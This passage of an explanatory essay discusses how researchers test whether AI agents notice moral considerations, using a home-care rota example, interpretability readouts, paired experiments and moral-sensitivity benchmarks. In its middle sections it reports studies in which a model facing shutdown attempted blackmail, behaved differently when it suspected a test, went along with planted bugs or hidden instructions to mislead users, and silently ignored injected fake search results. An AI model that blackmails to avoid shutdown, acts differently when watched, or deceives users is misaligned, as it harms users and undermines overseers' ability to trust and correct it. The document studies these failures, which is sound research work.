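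A concept can also appear in the readout without affecting the output. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the readout whatever the task. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" made the model name the wrong language, and answer "Victor Hugo" when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language. But when the model only had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish despite the replacement.

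One of their other experiments suggests a way to check what a concept's absence from the readout means. They asked the model different questions about an identical passage. "Adjective" appeared in the readout when they asked what part of speech would come next, but not when they asked for the next word, even though the model correctly produced an adjective. A researcher could likewise put "Which of these clients might be lonely?" in front of the home-care records. If "lonely" then appears in the readout beside Mrs Pruitt's name, the method can detect the concept in those records. If it disappears when the agent is asked only for a rota, its absence is decent evidence that the concept isn't entering the J-space during planning.

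The J-lens is also limited to concepts that have a single entry in the model's vocabulary. There is an entry for "alone" but probably none for "alone all day". Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, extend the method to phrases. They use a fixed prompt that asks the model to remember a phrase and then continues with an unrelated sentence about Paris. They record the activations during that sentence and subtract the usual background, so that what remains mostly reflects the phrase. They then measure how closely this pattern matches the activations they want to read, and rank the phrase alongside single words.

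The researchers tested this on five models with 2,400 incomplete sentences. One describes the boundary around an object whose gravity can trap light, so the model has to think of a black hole before it can complete the sentence with "event horizon". When the researchers supplied the right phrase as a candidate, it ranked in the top ten for 80 to 99 per cent of the sentences, depending on the model and the type of lens. When the method had to come up with the phrase itself, the figure was 23 to 62 per cent. The method is therefore much better at checking for a concern that someone already suspects is missing than at listing what the model has in mind. Before relying on it, a researcher should supply irrelevant phrases, such as "coastal erosion", and see how often they reach the top ten, because a phrase counts if it ranks highly at any of several layers and so has several chances to do so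 by accident.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, called a *chain of thought*. Anyone can read it without special tools, but it can leave out things the model has registered. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains that the J-space is separate from this written reasoning and works silently. In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. The readout contained "fake", "injection" and "fraud", but the model's reply ignored the results and never mentioned that they looked false. Gong and colleagues found something similar with two nearly identical puzzles, one of which contained a contradiction. The model they tested gave the same answer to both, but its activations matched the phrase "contradiction between the statements" only for the contradictory one.

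When reasoning takes many steps, a concern's absence from the chain of thought is probably stronger evidence that the model didn't consider it. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each point in the text and gave the model maths problems. The model did much better when it could write out its working than when it had to answer immediately, presumably because it could write down what it could no longer hold internally. Noticing that an old woman will be alone takes only one step, so an agent has little need to write it down.

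### Mrs Pruitt's Thursday

A paired test avoids most of these difficulties because it measures the choice directly. Suppose two carers are off sick on Thursday and the agent has to cancel one of two morning visits, Mrs Pruitt's or Mr Lowe's. Both clients have a pill dispenser and a meal in the fridge, and the visits require the same time and mileage. Mr Lowe lives with his wife, and Mrs Pruitt has a neighbour who usually spends Thursdays with her.

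The researcher writes two versions of the request. Mrs Pruitt's record shows that the neighbour is coming this Thursday in the first version and is away in the second. Everything else is identical, including the length of the note. If the agent cancels Mrs Pruitt's visit in the second version, she will be alone all day.

The two visits are closely matched so that an agent with no concern for company should cancel each about half the time, which makes a small influence easy to see. If Mrs Pruitt's visit were twice as long as Mr Lowe's, the agent might cancel it every time, and a weak concern for her company would have no visible effect.

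The researcher also needs a control that should change the choice, as diabetes did in the edited records. An insulin injection due that morning would work. A second control, such as a note that the neighbour has bought a new coat, should make no difference, so it shows how much the choice changes after any edit to the record.

Without the neighbour, Mrs Pruitt loses both company and someone who could call an ambulance if she fell. An agent that kept her visit because she might fall would have a concern for safety and perhaps none for loneliness. To separate the two concerns, the researcher could add a floor sensor that reports falls to the office in both versions. If the neighbour's absence then no longer affects the agent's choice, the agent was probably responding to the risk of a fall.

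### From "no effect" to "smaller than 8 points"

Suppose the researcher runs each version 400 times. The agent cancels Mrs Pruitt's visit 204 times when the neighbour is coming (51 per cent) and 200 times when the neighbour is away (50 per cent). The neighbour's absence seems to have lowered the cancellation rate by 1 percentage point, but this difference could easily be chance.

The margin of error for the difference between two proportions near 50 per cent, each measured over *n* runs, is 1.96 × √(0.25/*n* + 0.25/*n*), where 0.25 is 0.5 × 0.5 and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95 per cent confidence. With 400 runs each, this is 0.069, or about 7 points either way. The data are therefore compatible with the neighbour's absence making cancellation anywhere from 8 points less likely to 6 points more likely.

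The test therefore shows that any protective effect in this situation is smaller than about 8 points, not that the neighbour's absence has no effect. Reporting that limit also lets the next researcher see how sensitive the test was. If the true effect were 3 points, a test with 400 runs per version would find a statistically significant difference only about 14 per cent of the time.

Narrowing the range to 2 points either way takes about 4,800 runs per version. The uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so making it three and a half times smaller takes twelve times as many runs. Checking 200 considerations at that precision would take nearly two million runs, compared with 160,000 at 400 runs per version.

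Whether the extra precision justifies the additional runs depends on how large the effect ought to be. A manager would presumably want the agent to cancel Mrs Pruitt's visit very rarely when she would otherwise be alone all day, perhaps 5 per cent of the time, which would be an effect of 46 points. The upper bound of 8 points is far below that, and 50 runs per version, with a margin of about 20 points, would have been enough to show the shortfall. The larger test is useful mainly for distinguishing a very weak concern from none, which matters when nothing else can make up for the missing good.

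The researcher can also gain precision with fewer runs by pairing them. The calculation above treats the two sets of runs as unrelated. She could instead write 400 different cases, with different clients and rotas, run each one once in each version with the agent's randomness turned off, and count the cases in which the choice differs. If it differs in only 5 per cent of them, the margin is about 2.2 points, and 480 pairs would bring it down to 2.

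The varied cases are also more informative, since 4,800 runs of one Thursday would not show how the agent behaves on other days. The researcher should look at the direction of each change as well as the average. If the neighbour's absence leads the agent to keep ten visits it would otherwise have cancelled and cancel ten it would otherwise have kept, the average effect is zero, but the agent may be responding to company in opposite ways in the two sets of cases.

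### Removing or strengthening the concept

Researchers can also make the change inside the network. Yanai Elazar and co-authors introduced an early version of this method, *amnesic probing*, in 2021. They trained probes to find a linguistic property, such as part of speech, in a language model's activations. They then removed the directions the probes relied on and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. How easily a probe could find a property was a poor predictor of how much the model depended on it.

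Gurnee and colleagues have done the same with more abstract concepts. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 manages a company's email and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71 per cent of them it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. When the researchers removed the directions for "fake", "fictional", "scenario" and similar words, the model called the situation a test in only 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, or 7 per cent.

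The model's suspicion that it was being tested had therefore been affecting its choices. Other things also restrained it, since it still declined in the great majority of runs, often on ethical grounds. The first result, zero attempts in 180 runs, is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.7 per cent if the runs are independent. Suspicion could also affect the home-care test. If the note about the neighbour looks planted, the agent may keep Mrs Pruitt's visit because it suspects that somebody is checking, and the researcher would mistake this for a concern about loneliness. The note should therefore look like the hundreds of others in the file.

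Removing a concept and strengthening it answer different questions. If removing loneliness leaves the rota unchanged, the concept wasn't affecting it. If strengthening loneliness makes the agent keep Mrs Pruitt's visit, the connection between concept and choice exists, and the concept simply isn't active enough. Combined with the readout, the two interventions can help to locate the failure:

| Loneliness in the readout while planning | Effect of removing it | Effect of strengthening it | Likely explanation |
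|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | None | Agent keeps the visit more often | The concept doesn't come to mind |
| Present | None | None | The concept comes to mind but doesn't affect the choice |
| Present | Small | Larger | The concern is too weak |
| Absent | None | None | The concept neither comes to mind nor affects the choice, or the intervention doesn't work |

The last row is a worry because these interventions often fail even when the answer depends on the concept. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues swapped one concept for another, such as France for China, in questions that depended on it. The answer changed as expected in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present in the readout. A researcher who gets a null result for loneliness should therefore run the same intervention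 on a concept she knows affects the rota, such as insulin.

Strengthening has the opposite problem. If the researcher pushes too hard, the agent may fill its rotas with remarks about loneliness or produce bad rotas, and its choice about Mrs Pruitt would reveal little about how it normally behaves. The researcher should use the weakest push that has any effect and compare it with equally strong pushes in random directions. Even then, the test covers only one route through the network. If the agent responds to isolation automatically, as the model did to line length, removing the concept from the J-space might not affect the rota, even though changing the fact in the record would.

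### Studies of moral sensitivity

The home-care test checks one consideration that the researcher already has in mind. Studies of moral sensitivity check a wider range. In the 2025 study by Kilov and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 were among the models that did worse than the public when stories contained irrelevant details. The estimates imply that raters would prefer these two models' lists of features to the human ones about 45 and 47 per cent of the time, respectively.

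The researchers also recruited professional moral philosophers, but raters judged their answers no better than the public's. The philosophers may not notice more than other people in everyday stories, or raters may not reward an answer for a feature whose importance they don't see themselves. In the second case, the method would be least sensitive to the omissions that most people share.

Irrelevant material can also change what a model chooses. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short stories and images before unrelated moral questions. The 30 stories and 30 images were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, such as an account of a picnic or of a foul smell. One set of questions had 687 easy choices, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run, and 680 hard ones. The researchers measured how likely each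 model was to choose the option that followed a common moral rule. They tested the stories on GPT-4.1 and three small open models with three or four billion parameters.

Unpleasant stories made the models less likely to follow the rule, especially Llama 3.2 3B, whose probability of following it fell by more than 30 per cent on average in the easy cases. Part of this drop came from adding any story at all, since pleasant and neutral stories also lowered Llama's score. When Shaw and colleagues compared unpleasant stories with neutral ones, the largest average drop in the easy cases was a little over 10 per cent. The new-coat control is meant to detect this effect of adding any story. GPT-4.1 changed less, and the stories had no significant effect on how it judged other people's behaviour.

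Results from MORPH-1K, a benchmark of 1,000 moral cases, are more encouraging about newer models. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 write the cases to cover 50 combinations of moral themes, such as care and betrayal, in four social settings. They asked eight recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to list every morally relevant feature of each case, then asked again after adding one of Shaw and colleagues' stories, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat history.

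The researchers compared the lists without a human or AI judge. They used an embedding model to match each feature with the most similar one in the other list, then averaged the similarity scores, which have a maximum of 1. Lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model, so the researchers treated this range as the floor. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but the average similarity between lists for the original and altered versions stayed between 0.80 and 0.86. A much weaker model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, scored near or below the floor in several conditions, so the measure can detect a large failure.

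The measure may not detect the loss of a single consideration. Suppose a model lists ten features of a case, including a client's loneliness, but omits the loneliness when distractions are added. If the other nine features still match at 0.86 and the closest match for loneliness is 0.61, the average falls only to 0.835, well within the range the researchers found. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that the changes in the number of features might reflect moral differences that their measure is too coarse to detect.

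A stability test also can't detect a consideration that a model misses in both versions. If a model never lists loneliness, with or without the distractions, its answers match perfectly on that point. Kilov and colleagues note that a model giving the same generic answer to every case would look perfectly stable while being sensitive to nothing. Their evidence that models do well on the undistracted cases comes from earlier comparisons with people, but those comparisons tested older models. A language model wrote the cases, so a consideration that GPT-5.4 tends to overlook may hardly appear in the benchmark.

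The Thursday test changes something that should matter and checks whether the agent's choice changes, whereas a stability test changes something that shouldn't matter and checks whether the answer stays the same. An agent that planned every rota by drawing names from a hat would pass the stability tests but fail the Thursday test. The stability tests do catch an agent whose concern for Mrs Pruitt disappears when someone adds a long email about the weather.

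The results from MORPH-1K and from Shaw and colleagues don't necessarily conflict. The models in MORPH-1K are larger and newer, and most of those in the other study were small. The two studies also measured different things, and a model could list the same features with and without an unpleasant story but still choose differently, because listing a consideration doesn't ensure that it affects the choice. Kilov and colleagues caution that their results concern the ability to analyse written cases and shouldn't be used to infer how a model would act.

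### Considerations that nobody raised

In both studies, Kilov and colleagues told the models to look for morally relevant features. The home-care agent gets no such instruction, and it matters more whether a consideration comes to mind when the request is about something else.

Gurnee and colleagues looked at this on a small scale. In nine prompts, a user mentioned a recent death in passing while asking for practical help, for example with preserving a late relative's letters. They compared a Claude model before and after *post-training*, the stage in which developers turn a general text predictor into an assistant. Both versions wrote sympathetic replies. But words such as "grief" and "sorry" were high in the post-trained model's readout while it was still reading the request, whereas in the earlier version they tended to appear only once it was replying. In another prompt, a user said their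 pain had gone after taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous dose. "Dangerous" and "WARNING" appeared in the post-trained model's readout while it was still reading the message. With 1,000 mg, a standard dose, the readout contained "safe" instead.

So post-training can affect which considerations come to mind unprompted. But any developer would want an assistant to show sympathy for a bereaved user and alarm at an overdose, and in those cases the model gets the relevant facts directly from the person it is helping. Mrs Pruitt, by contrast, isn't part of the conversation, and the manager has asked for a rota.

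A test for agents could make the fact harder to find. Suppose the neighbour's absence is recorded only in last week's visit notes, which the agent can open but doesn't need for the task. The agent can fail by not opening the notes, by reading them without recognising what the absence means, or by recognising it and cancelling the visit anyway. The researcher can check the first from the log of files opened, the second from a readout, and the third from the rota. If the agent never opens the notes, a paired test will find no effect, even if the agent would have protected Mrs Pruitt had it known about the absence. The researcher should therefore also run the version in which the fact is in the request.

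Gurnee and colleagues used two agent-like tests in which the user hadn't raised the relevant issue. The first used 27 long transcripts in which an agent had looked for a software bug, found none, and planted a fake one. They put a model in the agent's position and asked for a brief progress report, to see whether it would admit the fabrication. The second used 100 scenarios in which a model played a professional, such as a medical consultant, with hidden instructions to mislead the user, who then asked an innocent question. On both tests, 0 meant the model volunteered the truth and 1 meant it went along with the deception. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.25 on the first test and 0.38 on the second.

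They then tried to make ethical considerations come to mind more readily. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through ten thousand tasks and asked questions such as whether it should be thinking about any principles it hadn't yet considered. They trained it to give thoughtful answers, based on the written principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow. They trained it only on these answers and didn't ask such questions during the tests. The scores fell to 0.07 and 0.05.

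Most of the improvement depended on ethical concepts in the J-space. The researchers removed the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection that the training had made more active. The trained model's score on the first test then rose from 0.07 to 0.22, close to the original model's 0.25. The same removal left the original model's score at 0.25, so those concepts had apparently made little or no difference to its reports. With only 27 transcripts and five reports on each, a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

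In the second test, by contrast, removing a similar set of 63 words raised the original model's score from 0.38 to 0.48, so ethical concepts had been restraining it somewhat in those scenarios. A concern can therefore affect a model's choices in one kind of situation and have no measurable effect in another. The trained model's score rose from 0.05 to only 0.23, so some of its improvement must have come from something other than these concepts.

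The training is a promising way to get a model to use concepts it has but doesn't apply, and it doesn't require anyone to demonstrate the right behaviour. But the model learned to reflect on principles that somebody had written down. If none of them covers company for isolated clients, training the agent to pause and reflect may not make it think of Mrs Pruitt.

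## Human lists of values as a checklist

An *inventory* is a list of values used to check what an agent fails to consider. A researcher can finish checking a list of nineteen values, but without a list she has no way of knowing when to stop looking. She chooses the list, checks whether the model has a concept for each item, and uses paired cases, like the one about Mrs Pruitt's neighbour, to test whether each item changes the agent's choices.

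Testing nineteen values with 400 pairs of cases each is feasible, since it takes 15,200 runs. But if none of the values affected the agent's choices, and each test had a 5 per cent chance of showing an effect by accident, there would be a 62 per cent chance of at least one false effect. A false effect makes a missing value look present, so the tester should repeat any test that the agent only narrowly passes.

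Turning a listed value into a test case is harder. Mrs Pruitt's record has no entry for "care", so a researcher has to edit something specific, such as pain. If the agent gives longer visits to clients in pain, the researcher will mark care as present, even if the agent does nothing for lonely clients. She will notice that omission only if the checklist separates loneliness from pain or she happens to test both.

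### How finely the lists divide things

*Moral Foundations Theory* traces people's moral judgements to a few basic concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Some versions add liberty, and a recent revision splits fairness into equality and proportionality. A rival theory reduces all of morality to harm, and another has seven domains based on kinds of cooperation, so the length of the checklist depends on which theory the researcher uses. Care includes both loneliness and broken bones, so a system could seem to pass that item while ignoring loneliness. The list also covers only moral concerns. The mind without boredom that Yudkowsky imagines could pass every item, since none of them concerns novelty.

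The psychologist Shalom Schwartz drew up a list of the values that motivate people, moral or not. The refined version has 19 values arranged in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. One of them is stimulation, roughly a taste for novelty and excitement, so checking an AI system's values against this list might reveal that a concern about boredom is missing. Loneliness still has no entry of its own and would probably come under benevolence.

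Schwartz's finer divisions make the values harder to recognise. In *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) trained classifiers to detect the 19 values in 74,000 sentences from news articles and political manifestos. They used a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a classifier misses a value or reports one that isn't there. Their best system averaged 0.33 over the 19 values, compared with about 0.73 for the simpler task of deciding whether a sentence expressed any value. Humility and hedonism rarely appeared, and neighbouring values such as benevolence and universalism were easy to confuse.

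Part of the problem was the usual rule that a classifier reports a value only when it puts the probability above one half. This rule under-reports rare values, and choosing a better cut-off raised a standard classifier's score from 0.28 to 0.32. A researcher who used such a classifier to identify the values expressed in an agent's written plans would tend to find rare values missing even when the plans expressed them.

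WordNet, a database that arranges English words from the specific to the general, is a much larger collection. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang et al., 2025) compared language models with it, testing thousands of words at many levels. With this arrangement, a researcher could test distress, then loneliness, then missing a familiar carer, and see at which level the agent's response disappears. But a longer list also produces more false null results. A test that detects 95 per cent of the concepts in a model will miss about 100 of every 2,000.

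A *rubric* is a list that somebody writes for a single case. An expert who had read Mrs Pruitt's record could include the item "considers that the carer is usually her only company". A rubric is as specific as a checklist can be, but it covers only what the expert thought of, and every case needs a new one.

### The foundations inside language models

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for the five foundations inside seven pairs of open models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each pair consisted of a plain text predictor and the assistant its developers had made from it. The researchers used about 200 short scenarios for each foundation, plus a set about breaches of social convention. For each foundation, they computed a direction by averaging a model's activations over that foundation's scenarios and subtracting the average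 over a contrasting set.

They then gave the models Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, and measured how strongly the activations pointed in each direction. All five directions separated the labelled posts from the comparison texts in all seven text predictors. Authority was the most distinct and loyalty the least. But at the minimum they report, a labelled post would outscore a comparison text only a little more than 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They also took each result from whichever layer separated the texts best.

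The text predictors already had the foundations before they were trained as assistants. This training made care more distinct in Llama 3.1 8B and made all five foundations less distinct in Qwen2.5 7B.

Yu and colleagues also tested each foundation by adding or subtracting its direction while a model filled in a standard questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the model's ratings rose and fell steadily with the amount added or subtracted. Steering with ten related sparse-autoencoder features instead had a larger effect in 17 of the 20 combinations they tried. This is good evidence that the directions can influence what a model says about its values, but much weaker evidence that they influence its choices. An agent could rate compassion highly on a questionnaire and still give Mrs Pruitt fifteen minutes.

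The sparse autoencoders also divided care more finely than the theory does. In the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B, some care features responded to physical suffering and others to emotional distress. A researcher could use features like these to split a broad item on her checklist before testing it.

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested whether models distinguish between the moral foundations. If a model had only a single signal for "this is about morality", a researcher who found six foundations would have found the same signal six times. The study used three text predictors from the research institute Ai2, with between 1.5 billion and 7.3 billion parameters. For each of six foundations, including liberty, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on 32 pairs of sentences and tested it on another eight. Each pair had one moral sentence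 and one neutral but otherwise similar sentence.

Every probe reached 100 per cent accuracy at some layer, but with so few test sentences the true accuracy could be as low as 79 per cent. The angles between the probes' directions were more informative. *Cosine similarity* is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The six foundations averaged 0.26 at a typical layer of the smallest model, while six non-moral concepts, such as tense and topic, averaged 0.013. The model therefore represents the foundations as distinct concepts with something in common. They might share emotional charge rather than morality, and Reblitz-Richardson names a test of this possibility as the main control still to run.

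The model did not group the foundations as Moral Foundations Theory does. The theory puts care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, in one group, and loyalty, authority and sanctity, which hold groups together, in another. This division never ranked higher than fourth among the ten ways to split the six foundations into two groups of three, though with only ten possibilities, no result could have been statistically significant. The model most often grouped care with sanctity.

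Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on dilemmas that set two foundations against each other, such as a nurse who gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would take hours. The directions for the two foundations accounted for only about 12 per cent of the direction for the dilemma, compared with 4 per cent for two unrelated foundations. Each dilemma probe learned from only 16 pairs of sentences, so some of the unexplained part must be noise. Even so, a researcher who found care and authority separately would learn little about how the model represents a conflict between them, and the home-care agent has to handle such conflicts all day.

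Neither study found a foundation missing, which is unsurprising because these ideas come up so often in human writing. Both relied on language models to write many or all of their example sentences. If the model that wrote the care examples tends to write about injuries and cruelty, the resulting direction for care may have little to do with loneliness.

### Philosophers' rubrics and what models left out

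Rubrics have produced the most detailed evidence, though its meaning is disputed. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 people with training in moral philosophy, about two-thirds of whom had doctorates, to write rubrics for 1,000 dilemmas. In some dilemmas a person asks for advice, and in others an AI has to act by itself. In one of these, a research agent could bend the reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. A second expert reviewed each rubric, which has at least 20 criteria weighted by importance. Of the 23,018 criteria, 39 per cent concern identifying the relevant considerations.

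The researchers had an AI judge decide whether the written reasoning of each of 14 models met each criterion. On average, the models met about half of the criteria for identifying considerations, from 32 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 69 per cent for one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. In a dilemma about using AI for mental-health support, Gemini 2.5 Flash did not mention the patients. The models met 81 per cent of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice.

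Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that such scores underestimate what models know. A good answer to a dilemma doesn't include every relevant consideration, so a model may be able to identify considerations that it leaves out. They therefore gave models the philosophers' task of writing a rubric. For 100 dilemmas, the AI judge from MoReBench decided whether each human criterion made the same point as something in the model's rubric.

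| Model | Share of the human rubric that the model's own rubric captured | Score of the model's free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

These results support the idea that a model may have a concept but fail to retrieve it when it is relevant. They also suggest that an easy precaution is to have the home-care agent list everything that might matter to a client before it plans her visits.

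The bottom row is a reason for caution, though. Llama 3.2 3B is tiny by current standards, yet it captured 81 per cent of the philosophers' points, only eight percentage points less than Claude Opus 4.6. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have plenty of moral knowledge, but another explanation is that the test is easy. The instructions asked for at least 20 criteria, and a list that includes "considers the effects on everyone involved" and "weighs short-term against long-term consequences" will seem to match many points in almost any rubric.

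Comparing each human rubric with a model's rubric for a *different* dilemma would be a useful control. If the judge still found 60 per cent of the human points in the mismatched rubrics, most of the 81 per cent would reflect generic criteria. The tests of moral sensitivity on MORPH-1K used unrelated cases as a baseline for the same reason.

The matching also depends on a language model's judgement. Chiu and colleagues had checked the judge against human graders on whether an answer met a criterion, not on whether two criteria make the same point. Zhu and Lazar also used an embedding model to compare the wording of the rubrics for all 500 public dilemmas, and found that 46.5 per cent of the human points had no close match in the models' rubrics. They warn that two criteria can express the same concern in very different words, so this figure is surely too high. The judge's figure for the share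 missed may be too low.

### What each side missed

To find out what the philosophers and the models had each overlooked, Zhu and Lazar compared the human rubrics with those of 11 models on 100 dilemmas, choosing the ones where the human rubrics seemed to contain the most unmatched points. They counted a point as missing from the other rubric only if the embedding comparison and GPT-5.4 independently found no match. This left 5,748 points that only the models had made and 2,542 that only the humans had made. These totals cover 11 comparisons per dilemma, so a human point that every model missed counts 11 times. On average, each model's rubric had about five points that the philosopher's lacked, and the philosopher's had about two that the model's lacked.

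| Kind of point | Only in the human rubric | Only in the model's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences, harm or benefit | 917 | 878 |
| Practical wisdom or framing | 542 | 2,559 |
| Uncertainty and limits of knowledge | 285 | 829 |
| Duties, rights or autonomy | 237 | 397 |
| Obligations of a role | 176 | 173 |

Most of the models' extra points concern how to reason well, such as connecting the argument to the conclusion, presenting both sides fairly or suggesting practical steps. Zhu and Lazar accept that some philosophers wouldn't count these as moral considerations. Without the rows for practical wisdom and uncertainty, the models' lead shrinks from 2.3:1 to about 1.4:1. List length also matters. In a random sample of 100 dilemmas, GPT-5.4, which had the biggest lead, wrote about 36 criteria per case, compared with about 23 for the philosophers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the smallest lead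 at 1.6:1, wrote about as many as the philosophers.

The philosophers more often raised a decision's particular effects on people's careers and reputations, on institutions, and on relationships and trust. In one dilemma, a journalist has to decide whether to write an admiring retrospective about a band whose singer faces credible allegations. The philosopher pointed out that the other band members might be blameless. GPT-5.4's answer left this out, but it did include the point that the journalist, a lifelong fan, might be biased. Across all the dilemmas, the models' answers had more points than the philosophers' about deception (185 to 23), dignity (50 to 4) and shame (47 to 4).

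Each side had gaps that the other could fill. The models' gaps are more worrying for Mrs Pruitt because her loneliness is a particular effect on one person, which a general remark about wellbeing would not cover.

This is also relevant to the last part of Zhu and Lazar's argument. They had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria in the public rubrics against MoReBench's own rule that a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include. They rewrote 44 per cent of the criteria, with Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewing the changes, after which the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. One original criterion required an answer to explain that refusing medication would leave a therapist with no clear way forward. The new version requires "the practical implications of declining medication".

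The rewriting shows that many low scores resulted from narrow criteria, and it probably makes the benchmark a fairer test of general competence. But it also makes the benchmark worse at detecting omissions. An agent that discussed tablets, meals and falls could satisfy a general criterion about a client's wellbeing without ever considering her need for company. In a separate check, all three judges rated the human criteria as less general than the models', but the judges were themselves language models and may all favor the kind of criteria that language models write.

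Zhu and Lazar say that without a human comparison nobody can tell whether meeting 60 per cent of a rubric is good or bad. MoReBench includes a small human comparison. To check the rubrics, Chiu and colleagues had experts write reasoning of about 500 words on 30 dilemmas, and the high-quality attempts averaged 0.53 and 0.55 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Those figures aren't directly comparable with the models' scores, but they suggest that good human answers also leave out many of the listed considerations. An answer that doesn't mention a consideration is therefore poor evidence that the person or model lacks that concern, unless the same consideration is missing from answer after answer.

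In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) compared models' advice on detailed real-life dilemmas with people's judgements of the same cases. The models often appealed to the same values as people, but they relied too heavily on a narrower set, and they did worst at reflecting the range of opinion where people disagreed. A prompting method that encouraged the models to consider more values substantially reduced the gap between models and people.

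This fits with Zhu and Lazar's result that a model searches widely when it has to produce twenty criteria, but uses its favourites when a user asks for advice. The home-care agent is in the second situation, since no one has asked it for a list of criteria. Zhu and Lazar caution that a model could write excellent rubrics and still fail in messier settings, where it has to work out for itself what matters.

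### Estimating what is on neither list

Even a good result against a list doesn't show what the list omits. Comparing models with lists can occasionally expose a mistake in a list. When Boggust and colleagues had four medical experts audit a set of hospital records, the experts found diseases classified in ways that departed from the World Health Organization's standards, and also noticed known faults in the standards themselves. But this can only reveal items that are in the wrong place on a list, and doesn't identify missing ones.

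Two lists can at least give an estimate of how many values are missing, through *capture–recapture*, a method biologists use to count animals. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) describes how they catch and tag some animals, release them, and later catch a second group. If 40 per cent of the second group have tags, the first catch presumably included about 40 per cent of the whole population. Researchers have used the same reasoning to estimate the number of faults in software and the number of relevant articles a literature search has missed.

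Suppose a team of carers lists 20 considerations that matter in home care, and a team of clients' relatives lists 30. Twelve are on both lists. The carers thought of 12 of the relatives' 30 items, or 40 per cent. If they also thought of 40 per cent of everything that matters, then their 20 items are 40 per cent of the total, which must be 50:

20 × 30 ÷ 12 = 50.

Together the lists contain 20 + 30 − 12 = 38 different items, so an estimated total of about 50 leaves about 12 considerations on neither list. With lists this short, the margin of error on the total is about 14 either way, so it could be anything from 38, if nothing is missing, to about 64.

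The estimated total also depends on what counts as the same item. If one list has "isolation" and the other has "someone to talk to", a strict matcher may treat them as different and a lenient one as the same. With 8 shared items the estimate is 75, and with 15 it is 40. The disagreement between Zhu and Lazar's AI judge and their embedding comparison would therefore matter a great deal here.

The method assumes that an item on one list is no more likely than any other item to be on the second list. People who write lists of values tend to read the same books and come from similar places, so the assumption usually fails and the estimate is too low. If both teams had started from the same training manual and their lists had 18 items in common, the estimated total would be 33, and only one consideration would seem to be missing.

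The estimate can be too low even if the teams don't share a manual. Suppose that 100 considerations really matter. Forty are familiar, and a typical team has a 60 per cent chance of thinking of each. The other 60 are obscure, and the chance is 10 per cent. Two teams that never meet would each list about 30 items and share about 15, giving an estimated total of 60. Together they would have found about 45, so they would believe that they had missed 15 considerations when they had missed 55.

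Agreement between models and philosophers is limited evidence that the models' lists are complete, because the two are not independent. Claude Opus 4.6 learned from an enormous amount of text that surely included a great deal of moral philosophy, so it would tend to miss what philosophers have seldom written about. Its 89 per cent capture of the philosophers' list would imply that its rubrics include about 89 per cent of everything that matters in a case only if the two lists were independent.

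A third list helps somewhat. According to *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies these methods to deaths in the Gaza conflict, researchers with several lists can allow for some dependence between them but must still assume that no interaction involves all the lists at once. The home-care service could add a list from clients, but carers, relatives and clients may all overlook what matters to people with advanced dementia, and no calculation from the three lists would reveal that.

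A single list can also be used to estimate what it is missing if it records how often each item came up. *The Statistical Compass* (2026), a guide to statistical reasoning, describes how Ronald Fisher and two colleagues used the species that collectors had seen only once or twice to learn about those that nobody had yet seen. Later researchers applied a similar method to Shakespeare's vocabulary and concluded that he knew at least 35,000 words beyond those in his works.

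Suppose the manager asks 60 clients what they value about their visits, and they give 200 answers in all, including 16 that only one person gave. A standard rule puts the chance that the next answer will be new at 16 in 200, or 8 per cent. If the manager keeps asking until very few answers come from only one person, she can be fairly confident that she has heard most of what clients like these would say. The rule doesn't cover clients who can't answer, or things that nobody would mention to a manager.

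All of these methods estimate how many considerations are missing, but none identifies any of them. The estimate still helps in deciding whether to keep looking. If 12 out of 50 considerations are estimated to be missing, that is a reason to ask more people, and different kinds of people, before trusting the checklist.

### Whose list

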